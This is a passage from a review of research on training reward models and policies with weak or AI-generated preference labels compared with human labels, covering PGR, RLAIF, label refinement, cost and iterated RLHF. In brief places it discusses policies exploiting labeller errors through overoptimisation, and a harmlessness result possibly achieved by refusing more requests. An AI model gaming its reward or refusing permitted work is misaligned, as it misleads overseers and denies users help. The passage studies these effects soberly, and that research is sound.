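The last term is the misfit, the part of the teacher's labels that the student fails to reproduce. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07. The proof is geometric. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two of them is also in the set. Training selects the function in this set closest to the teacher. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

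The theorem assumes numerical predictions, squared error, unlimited data and, typically, a student that trains only its last layer. Preference training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem explains how a student can improve on its teacher but does not predict by how much. Fitting the teacher too well is also a risk, because the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the student's predictions differ from the teacher's.

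Burns and colleagues saw something similar in their reward models. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on human labels first rose and then fell, often before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised recovery by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point required true labels.

They tried several ways to make students copy fewer of the teacher's errors. One added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. On the language tasks, this raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the strongest student. For reward models, it worked better to first fine-tune the student to predict all the responses in the preference data, both good and bad, without showing it any preferences. This increased recovery by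 about 10 to 20 points, and also choosing the best stopping point brought it to between 30% and 40%. Tao and Li's student models also learned to write responses before they saw any comparisons, which may be one reason they did well.

### Why accuracy and gold scores give different verdicts

The two studies measure success from different starting points. PGR counts only the student's improvement over its teacher. Tao and Li compare the student with a policy trained on human labels, so their measure also includes what the student learned from the teacher. In the invented example, where the teacher, student and ceiling model have accuracies of 65%, 66% and 75%, the student recovers 10% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. Measured from guessing (50%), the student gains 16 points and the ceiling model gains 25, so the student achieves 64% of the gain available from human labels.

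Accuracy also weighs all pairs equally, while mistakes on close pairs do a policy little harm. For example, Tao and Li's weak labels agree with the human labels on 60.6% of pairs, which is only 21% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, but they keep 81% of the human gold gap. A reward model trained on them could do badly on held-out human labels and still push a policy in roughly the right direction.

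Tao and Li also prefer generated text as the test because, they argue, noise in human labels makes accuracy on held-out human labels a questionable measure. But random noise cannot explain a low PGR. If a fifth of the test labels flip at random, the accuracies of 65%, 66% and 75% in the invented example become 59%, 59.6% and 65%. The student still covers a tenth of the gap, because the noise shrinks the student's gain and the full gap by the same factor.

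Systematic errors in the crowdworkers' labels could explain this. If crowdworkers favour confident answers, the ceiling model learns to favour them too, which raises its score on a test labelled by the same crowdworkers. A student that did not learn this preference would appear to have recovered less, although its judgment might be better. Researchers would need labels from a more careful source to find out how often this happens.

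Tao and Li measured how closely different models' responses resembled the human-chosen ones. Across prompts, these similarity scores correlated more strongly between the students trained on weak and on human labels ($R^2 = 0.58$) than between the weakly trained student and its labeller ($R^2 = 0.49$). Tao and Li see this as a sign that the student went beyond imitating its labeller. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the two students are also the same size and started from the same base model, so they would probably resemble each other anyway.

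Gold scores are also limited, because they measure label quality only under the amount of optimisation used in the experiment. Tao and Li trained their students with a single round of DPO. Burns and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and leave open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable under it. A labeller's errors on close pairs may be harmless at first but matter more once a policy has learned to exploit them.

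The choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference, because students have recovered much more of the accuracy gap on other preference data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Their 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher matched 69.5% of held-out human labels. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's labels reached 72.6%, the same to one decimal place as a model trained on the human labels, which means it recovered almost 99% of the gap. The low recovery on ChatGPT's data may therefore be specific to that dataset or to how the OpenAI team trained its models.

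### What happens on a different dataset?

Tao and Li had their labeller relabel pairs from the dataset it had learned from. In practice, a developer usually needs labels for new prompts and for responses from newer models. Le and colleagues tested how well weakly trained reward models perform on datasets they weren't trained on. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained the teacher on half of the training pairs, used it to give soft labels to the other half, and trained the student on that newly labelled half. They then tested both models on the other two datasets in the same category, without further training.

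The table shows the accuracy of Llama models in one of these experiments, in which the training data came from HelpSteer3:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (1B) | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student (8B), weak labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Same model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Same model, original labels of the test dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

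The student does better than its teacher on all three datasets, but only slightly better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. A developer who looked only at the 75.7% figure would miss the weak result.

Most of the student's shortfall on unfamiliar datasets comes from training on one dataset and testing on another, and would occur with human labels too. On Anthropic Helpful, the student is 18.2 points behind a model trained on that dataset's own labels. When the student learns from the original HelpSteer3 labels instead of weak ones, 11.7 points of that gap remain, and the weak labels account for the other 6.6. Across all the experiments, the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets was 6.4 points, of which weak labels accounted for only 1.2.

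The datasets also differ so much that some loss of accuracy is expected. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens and chosen responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. Lower accuracy may mean that a reward model learned superficial features of its training data, or that the two groups of labellers had different standards. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these causes.

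Students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way beat their teachers in 9 of 12 tests on the dataset they were trained on and in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. Adding the extra loss term from Burns and colleagues did not reliably help. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, it lowered accuracy on that dataset to 71.9%, below the teacher's 74.0%, but raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to 61.0%.

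Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels damages general knowledge the student acquired in pretraining. Their method, Anchor, penalises the student when its internal representation of a response moves away from that of the original pretrained model. Anchor reduced the average loss that weak labels caused on unfamiliar datasets from 1.2 points to 0.2. In the experiment above, it raised the student's accuracy to 77.6% on HelpSteer3, 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful and 71.8% on UltraFeedback.

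Anchor also helped the student pick the best of four responses from UltraFeedback, a task where random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. After training on HelpSteer3, the student succeeded 45.2% of the time without Anchor and 48.9% with it. A student trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 53.6% even without Anchor.

Anchor did not help in every case. A Qwen3 student trained with it on HelpSteer3 reached 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, while its smaller teacher reached 59.4%. A student trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the teacher, at 58.4%, so better labels would not have helped here because the dataset was the wrong one.

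### Recovery figures above 1,000%

PGR becomes unstable when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling model. In one experiment with Qwen3 models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmlessness, Le and colleagues report a recovery of 1,537.5%. The teacher's accuracy was 87.97%, the ceiling model's 88.05% and the student's 89.20%:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{89.20 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{1.23}{0.08} = 15.375$$

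The student was only 1.23 points better than its teacher. The recovery figure is huge because it divides that gain by the gap between the ceiling model and the teacher, which was 0.08 points, or about one pair in the 1,222-pair test set. Accuracies in this experiment varied by roughly half a point between training runs, so the ceiling model could easily have scored below the teacher. If it had scored 87.89%, the same student's recovery would have been −1,537.5%.

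A small loss can also produce a large negative PGR. With Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, the teacher scored 76.97%, the student 76.56% and the ceiling model 77.43%. The student was only 0.41 points below the teacher, but its PGR was −89%. PGR is informative only when the gap between teacher and ceiling is much larger than the variation between runs, and readers need all three accuracies to check this. Le and colleagues report PGR mainly for comparison with earlier work, and also give the difference in accuracy between student and teacher.

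### Using weak comparisons to repair the training data

In HH-RLHF, the policy can learn from responses that are much better than its own. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied a harder case, in which both the example answers and the preference labels are unreliable. They trained a small model on correct answers for tasks in mathematics, database querying and safe instruction-following. This model then wrote example answers for new prompts, and many of its answers were wrong. They trained a second copy of the small model to tell the correct answers from worse ones, and used it as the labeller. Finally, they trained a larger model to imitate the example answers, had it write pairs of responses, and trained it with DPO on the labeller's labels for those pairs.

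By imitating the small model's answers, the larger model became more accurate than the small one, though it remained far below the accuracy it could reach with correct examples. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger model worse. When a perfect labeller replaced the small model on the mathematics problems, DPO improved the larger model, so the weak labels were at least partly responsible for the earlier poor results.

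Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting demands on $\beta$, which controls how far DPO lets the policy move from its starting point. A small $\beta$ gave the best results with perfect labels but led to overoptimisation with weak ones, where only a large $\beta$ produced any improvement. But a large $\beta$ prevented the big changes the policy needed to unlearn the errors in its examples. Tao and Li obtained high gold scores with a small $\beta$ on weak labels. This suggests that their labeller's errors were less harmful, or that the gold model was less sensitive to them than a check of final answers is.

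The labeller's training may have contributed to the problem. It learned from pairs containing a correct answer and an answer from a small, partly trained model, but then had to compare two answers from a larger model. A labeller can lose much of its accuracy after such a change, as the results on unfamiliar datasets show.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same weak labeller to improve the example answers instead of the policy. Each round has five steps:

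1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not see, so that it cannot simply repeat the errors it learned from those examples.
3. Ask the labeller to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace an existing answer if the labeller prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the dataset per round and starting with the labeller's most confident choices.
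5. Train a fresh model on the updated examples, starting again from the pretrained model.

Each model starts fresh, so it can move far from the previous model without carrying over earlier errors. The method beat DPO in all four settings with weak model labels. On mathematics, it helped more when the larger model had 70 billion parameters than when it had 7 billion.

Ye and colleagues state that the examples improve as long as the labeller picks the better answer more than half the time, but this depends on how good the new answers are. Among cases in which exactly one of the two answers is correct, a labeller that is right 55% of the time improves the dataset if the existing answer is correct in 40% of them, but makes it worse if the existing answer is correct in 70%. The labeller therefore has to be more accurate as the examples get better. The comparisons are still necessary, because the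 models got worse when the researchers replaced answers without using the labeller.

They also repeated the experiment with workers under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later replaced that answer with the model's, which was about the machine-learning method. In more than 20% of comparisons, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human-written one.

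Label refinement again improved the model faster than DPO, as judged by GPT-4o, but DPO did better than it had with the small model's labels. With a small $\beta$, DPO improved the policy quickly before levelling off, much as it had in the experiments with poor examples and a perfect labeller. The hurried workers seem to have been better at comparing answers than at writing them.

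## Does fine-tuning on model labels work as well as fine-tuning on human labels?

When only the labels differed, human raters liked policies trained on model labels about as much as policies trained on human labels. Experiments that changed the whole dataset suggest that the responses can matter more than the labeller. They also show that model-generated data give much better results per dollar at small budgets.

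### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, give helpful replies and give harmless replies. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels for the same pairs. The reward models and policies were all versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. For the first two tasks, people then ranked the responses from both policies and the starting model, with no ties allowed. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy named in each row, before and after an adjustment for length:

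| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the unadjusted differences between RLAIF and RLHF is statistically significant, but human labels could still be slightly better. Elsewhere in the study, a difference between win rates of 68% and 71% had a p-value of 0.07, which implies a margin of error of roughly three points. If the results for summaries are equally precise, human labels could be about five points better there.

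Lee and colleagues adjusted for length because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model (164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, compared with 132). They fitted a model that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to predict choices between summaries of equal length. The adjustment removed more than half of each policy's advantage over the starting model, but the two policies remained close to each other.

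For harmlessness, raters judged each response separately, because many responses were equally safe. They rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. This difference is significant, but the raters did not judge whether the responses were useful, so a policy could have scored well by refusing more requests. The reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human labels slightly better than the one trained on model labels, at 72.1% against 69.7%. The crowdworkers who labelled the data may therefore have had a different standard of harm from the people who rated the policies.

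The reward models in the summarisation experiment differed in more than the source of their labels. The one for AI labels started from a version of PaLM 2 XS already fine-tuned on summaries, while the one for human labels started from the plain version. Each was about a point more accurate on held-out human labels than it was when started from the other version, so this difference probably had little effect. The AI labels were also soft, while the human labels were hard. Lee and colleagues chose the final checkpoint of every policy partly by using a prompted model as a judge, so a model had some influence over the RLHF policies too.

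### How different labels can produce equal policies

PaLM 2 L's labels differed from the human labels on 22% of summary pairs, 31% of helpfulness pairs and 28% of harmlessness pairs. The summary figure covers only pairs the human labeller was confident about, so disagreement across the full training set was probably higher.

Policies trained on human and model labels can perform equally well even if the labels often differ, as long as most disagreements are on close pairs. Suppose that 60 of 100 pairs have a clearly better response and the other 40 are equally good. A person and a model judge each choose correctly on 95% of the clear pairs, with independent errors, and choose at random on the rest. They will disagree on about 26 pairs, 20 of them equal and 6 clear. Yet each makes only 3 harmful mistakes, and reward models trained on the two sets of labels would learn nearly the same thing.

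People agree with each other on only 73% to 77% of TL;DR pairs, so a second person would also have changed many of the labels. Some of the human labels that the judge contradicted were probably wrong. The reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human labels better on every task, by 5.1 points on summaries and 8.2 on helpfulness, but they did not produce better policies. They may have predicted better partly because they learned habits that the original labellers shared but the final raters did not.

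The tie between model and human labels would be less likely if the judge's mistakes on clear pairs all favoured the same feature, because systematic errors do not average out. The tie might also disappear under stronger optimisation or with a more capable policy. If PaLM 2 XS could not write much better summaries under any reward, better labels would have made little difference.

Policies with equal win rates can have different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF policy's summaries sometimes included plausible but invented details, such as the age of a post's writer, while the RLAIF policy's summaries sometimes had run-on sentences. A blind comparison of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

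### A smaller judge and direct scoring

Lee and colleagues also replaced PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS, a judge of the same size as the policy. In another version, PaLM 2 XS scored each response during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between. The results for summaries were:

| Source of the reward | Agreement with human labels | Preferred to the starting model | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
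| Human labels | – | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L labels | 78.0% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS labels | 62.7% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS scores | not reported | 74% | 65% |

The small judge agreed with people 15 points less often than the large judge. But the policy fine-tuned on the small judge's labels did only 3 points worse than the large judge's policy before the adjustment, and no worse after it.

Direct scoring worked better than training a reward model on the same judge's labels. Raters preferred the policy trained with direct scores 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the judge's information and becomes outdated as the policy's responses change. Switching from comparisons to ratings may also have helped by avoiding PaLM 2 XS's severe position bias. On helpfulness, the trained policy beat the starting policy 66% of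 the time, even though the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy.

A small change in agreement with human labels can also have a large effect. Lee and colleagues trained two more summarisation policies on labels from PaLM 2 L, one using a basic prompt (76.1% agreement) and the other a detailed prompt with reasoning (78.0%). Raters preferred the policy based on the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. This policy beat the starting model 67% of the time, while the same labelling method gave 71% in the main experiment, so results vary by several points between runs or rating sessions. Two policies are too few to conclude that a two-point increase in agreement raises the win rate by nine points.

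### Imitating a stronger model instead

A language model that can label responses can also write them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested which of these is the better use of a strong model. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and trained several base models in three ways:

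- The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preference labels on the rest through DPO.
- The model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding GPT-4's labels to GPT-3.5's examples raised the win rate, in some cases by more than 10 points. But training on GPT-4's own examples worked as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote the initial examples too, its labels added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude provided both the examples and the labels.

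Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 answers of known quality. A weak student's answers centre on the 40th percentile of quality and a teacher's on the 80th. The student improves when trained on perfect labels for 500,000 pairs of its own answers, but it improves more when trained to imitate the teacher. The labels can only rank answers that appear in the pairs, and the student rarely produces any as good as the teacher's.

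Which model wrote the responses made little difference when neither was much stronger than the other. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs that included its own responses and 68.5% when Llama 7B's responses replaced them. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. The base model mattered more, as Mistral's win rate was 23.5 points higher than Llama's when both were trained on the same dataset.

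GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training pairs and evaluate the results, which should have favoured the models trained on its labels. But it may also prefer text that resembles its own, which would favour the models that imitated it. Human ratings would help to separate these effects.

The study also used no human labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against applying its conclusion to RLHF. People can often recognise a detailed, accurate answer that they lack the time or knowledge to write, so human comparisons can teach a model things that are missing from human-written examples. Imitation also requires a stronger model to copy, which the developer of the strongest model does not have.

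### Labels based on model size

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, produced useful labels without a judge. They started from the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In that recipe, strong models respond to 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the responses to decide which are labeled chosen and which rejected. They kept the prompts and the starting model, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. They assumed the larger model was better and did not compare the two responses.

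The table shows the average score on 11 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and coding:

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

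The two sets of labels for the Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses differed on 19.5% of pairs, but the average benchmark scores differed by only half a point. This is a second case in which reversing about a fifth of the labels barely changed the result. Geng and colleagues mention one exception, AlpacaEval 2, which is the only one of the 11 benchmarks that measures preferences between open-ended responses. The choice of labeller may therefore affect how much people like a model's answers more than the average score suggests.

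Qwen 3B scored 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, so the policy ended up better than the model whose responses it was trained to prefer. A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. After imitating responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1. Reversing those labels reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1. DPO trained the model to write more or fewer headings depending on which response was preferred, and the change went far beyond the number in either response.

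Geng and colleagues also prove that weak teachers can improve a stronger student in a simplified setting. The student and two teachers are linear classifiers, each represented by a vector. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between its vector and the true one, and its error rate is $\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers pushes it along the difference between the teachers' vectors. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student is very likely to improve if

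$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 s$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ belong to the better and worse teachers, $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student, and $s$ measures how much the push reinforces the student's existing errors. Suppose the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of 67% and 60%, and the student has a cosine of 0.8, or 80% accuracy. The left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student improves if $s$ is below 0.09. Unrelated errors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, which makes $s$ close to zero. Real models that learned from similar text may share errors, and then $s$ could be much larger.

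The labels still have to rank the responses correctly on average. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model, its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2. But correct rankings are not always enough. Training the Tülu model to prefer Qwen 72B's responses to those of the 14B or 32B version made it worse than it was before preference training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses were much better than the model's own, DPO made it less likely to write either.

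Labelling by size works only when the two responses come from models of clearly different ability. If the same policy wrote both, as developers often prefer, a human or a model has to compare them. The study shows that choosing responses carefully can make a judge unnecessary, but it does not compare model labels with human ones.

### What the same budget buys

Most comparisons use the same number of human-labelled and model-labelled pairs, although human labels cost much more. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead set the same budget for each type of label. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for helpfulness and summarisation.

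The human data for helpfulness came from HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), and the human data for summaries came from TL;DR, all existing datasets. To make the synthetic data, the team had an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model write conversations or Reddit-style posts in the voice of randomly chosen personas, then write two responses to each. Qwen3 32B judged every pair 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. The team trained each policy first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO.

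The researchers assumed a price of $1.30 for a human pair. Their synthetic pairs cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, so the same budget bought very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

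The researchers measured how often another model, gpt-oss-20b, preferred a policy's response to the chosen response in a human-labelled test set. Each test set contained 2,048 prompts, and they trained every configuration twice.

On helpfulness, the models gained most of their improvement from synthetic data within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off. Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its responses that stopped in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on the human data, HelpSteer3, stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000. At $13,000, human data passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The researchers tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up at a much lower price.

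On summaries, human data did not match synthetic data for any model. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, then rose to 42% after 6,000 and 53% after 12,000, still well below its best result with synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a few examples disrupted an ability Qwen already had, whereas Llama and Olmo could hardly summarise before training.

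On summaries, about 5,200 synthetic pairs provided most of the improvement, and 10,000 human pairs never matched the best result from synthetic data, so synthetic data would have been the better choice even at equal prices. On helpfulness, 10,000 human pairs beat every amount of synthetic data for two of the three models, but they were far more expensive.

Mixing human and synthetic data did not help. The researchers split $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human data. With 99% spent on human data, the helpfulness mix still contained about 9,900 human pairs and 12,700 synthetic ones. No mix had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone, and for Llama's summaries every mix did worse than both, at 52% to 56%. Lee and colleagues also trained a summarisation policy on human and AI labels combined. It beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with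 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. These experiments did not target human labelling at the cases where the judge was most likely to be wrong, so a mix that did might still help.

### Whether the labels explain the result

Banerjee and colleagues compare datasets that differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so their results do not isolate the effect of the labels. Many of the TL;DR summaries came from 2020 models, while the synthetic summaries came from a much newer one. Each policy starts by imitating the chosen responses, so better writing could give the synthetic data an advantage even if its labels were no better. Relabeling the pairs in the human datasets with Qwen3 32B would test this directly.

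Results on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit comment scores, provide some evidence that responses can be the problem. All three models performed worse after training on it. Filtering the data by topic and score did not fix this, so Banerjee and colleagues mainly blame the preference signal. But Lee and colleagues had found no meaningful improvement on SHP from either the human preferences or AI labels after adjusting for length. If the labels were the only problem, replacing them should have helped, so forum comments may be poor examples for an assistant.

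The choice of test also matters. The test prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, and the researchers modelled the synthetic helpfulness data on that dataset and filtered them to a similar length. HelpSteer3's conversations are much longer. The similar format cannot fully explain the results, because training on Anthropic's own data worked less well than training on HelpSteer3.

For summaries, the judge's instructions prioritized concise, well-formatted answers, even if they covered somewhat less. The policies trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, and those trained on human data averaged 213, so the instructions may have widened the gap. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions for each task. On summaries, the judge agreed with one researcher 78% of the time and with the other 66%, while the researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time. With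 only 50 examples, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. The researchers' agreement with the judge does not show that other people would share its preferences.

### How much a label costs

The estimated price difference depends heavily on what the buyer has to pay for:

| Estimate | What the price covers | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A label for an existing pair of summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
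| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | A new conversation, two responses and a label | $1.30 | $0.010 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | A new post, two summaries and a label | $1.30 | $0.019 |

Lee and colleagues based their price for model labels on GPT-4's 2023 rates, with two runs per pair to reduce position bias. They based their price for human labels on Google's annotation service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words. These prices exclude the costs of training annotators and setting up the model labeling system.

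The $1.30 in the newer estimate comes from an Anthropic red-teaming project, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. This may be too low for HelpSteer3, where three to five people with relevant skills compared each pair, and too high for a developer who already has the responses and needs only a quick choice. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they varied the price from $1.00 to $1.60. Even at 67 cents, the 10,000 human pairs would have cost $6,700, several times the largest synthetic budget.

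Judging accounted for almost all of the cost of the synthetic data. For the helpfulness data, generating the text cost about $16 and judging it cost $1,053, because the judge evaluated every pair 32 times. Two judgments per pair would have reduced the total cost to less than a tenth of a cent per pair, though probably with noisier labels. The price excludes the earlier investment in the models. Geng and colleagues note that the Tülu model, which Banerjee and colleagues used as their generator, had been trained on human-written and GPT-4o responses.

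Strong commercial judges can still be expensive for academic teams. Scoring the Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or nearly 4 cents per prompt, while labelling responses by the size of the model that wrote them costs nothing once the responses exist.

### What developers disclose

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce data for the most popular language models, but the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest ones is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has publicly released the model's full human preference data together with the methods used to collect them. The largest recent human datasets that developers have released are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections.

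Much more is public about open recipes that use AI labels. Tülu 3 and its relative OLMo 2 both used preference data scored by GPT-4o, and other researchers can rerun or modify the process, as Geng and colleagues did. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. Much of the remaining demand for human work is for writing prompts and for tasks at the limits of what models can do.

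Because of this difference in openness, independent teams can test new judges as soon as they appear but often have to compare them with human labels from 2020 or 2022. A developer with newer private labels, detailed instructions and regular checks on its annotators might get better results from human data than these comparisons suggest.

Lambert gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract for such data, about 32 times the largest budget that Banerjee and colleagues tested. A typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and teams often discard much of the early data because of quality problems. For a developer who can afford such a contract, the price per label may matter less than the quality that each source can eventually reach. A prompted judge can also label a new policy's responses immediately, while human labels may arrive after the team has moved on to another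 version.

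## How does quality change over successive generations of data?

When an outside labeller judges each new policy's responses, quality usually improves for a few rounds and then levels off. Policies that learn from their own labels also win more comparisons each round, at least when GPT-4 judges them, but their agreement with human judgments hardly changes. The main experiments stop after three to five rounds, so predictions about longer runs rest mostly on theory and small simulations.

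### Where each round's labels come from

In one generation of data, the current policy writes responses, a labeller compares them, and the developer trains a new policy using the comparisons. The new policy writes the responses for the next generation. Developers repeat the process because a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to its training data, and the policy soon starts to write different ones as it trains.

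When the policy itself or its predecessor labels the data, a mistake in one round's labels changes the model that labels the next round. This does not happen when the labels come from people or a fixed gold model, although labelling may still get harder as the responses improve.

### Fresh human labels every week

Bai and colleagues collected new human labels roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, they used their best RLHF policies to write responses, added the crowdworkers' new comparisons to the existing ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they used several versions of the policy at once.

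Their helpfulness data fall into three parts, depending on which model wrote the responses:

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model with no preference training | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection-sampled | Usually the best of 16 samples, according to a reward model trained on the base data | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | 67% |

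The final reward model, trained on all three datasets, scored the rejection-sampled responses higher than the base ones, and the online responses higher still. This is weak evidence of better quality, because the rejection-sampled responses were those an earlier reward model had scored highest, and the online policies had been trained to raise such scores. The final reward model learned from much of the same data, so it would probably give these responses high scores too.

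The falling accuracy in the last column fits the claim that responses improved, since pairs of similar quality are harder to judge. For the same reason, human labels may get noisier as the policy improves, even if the labellers work just as carefully.

In a more independent test, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge two policies trained with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy was trained on the base data alone and the other on an equal mixture of the three datasets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so its advantage did not come from having more data. Better labels may partly explain the advantage, because the base data came first and the researchers believe that the crowdworkers' work improved during the project.

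A 1-point gain in the reward model's score should correspond to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate, but the scores did not accurately predict how much the online policies improved in crowdworkers' ratings. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policies' responses.

### Four rounds with a fixed gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, replaced the people with a gold model so that they could compare many versions of the loop. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from human labels. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models 70 million or 160 million. Each round had four steps:

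1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labelled the pairs.
3. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model.
4. They trained a policy against the proxy with reinforcement learning, and the gold model scored its responses to 2,000 other instructions at regular intervals.

They ran four rounds, in most cases with eight random seeds, and varied what they carried over from one round to the next:

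| Choice | Options tested | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round's pairs, a sample of the same size from all rounds, or all pairs pooled | All pairs pooled |
| Reward model | The latest one, the average or lowest score of all of them, or one model with averaged weights | The latest one, trained on pooled data |
| Starting point for the policy | The previous policy, a blend of its weights with those of its own starting point, or the original fine-tuned model | The original fine-tuned model |

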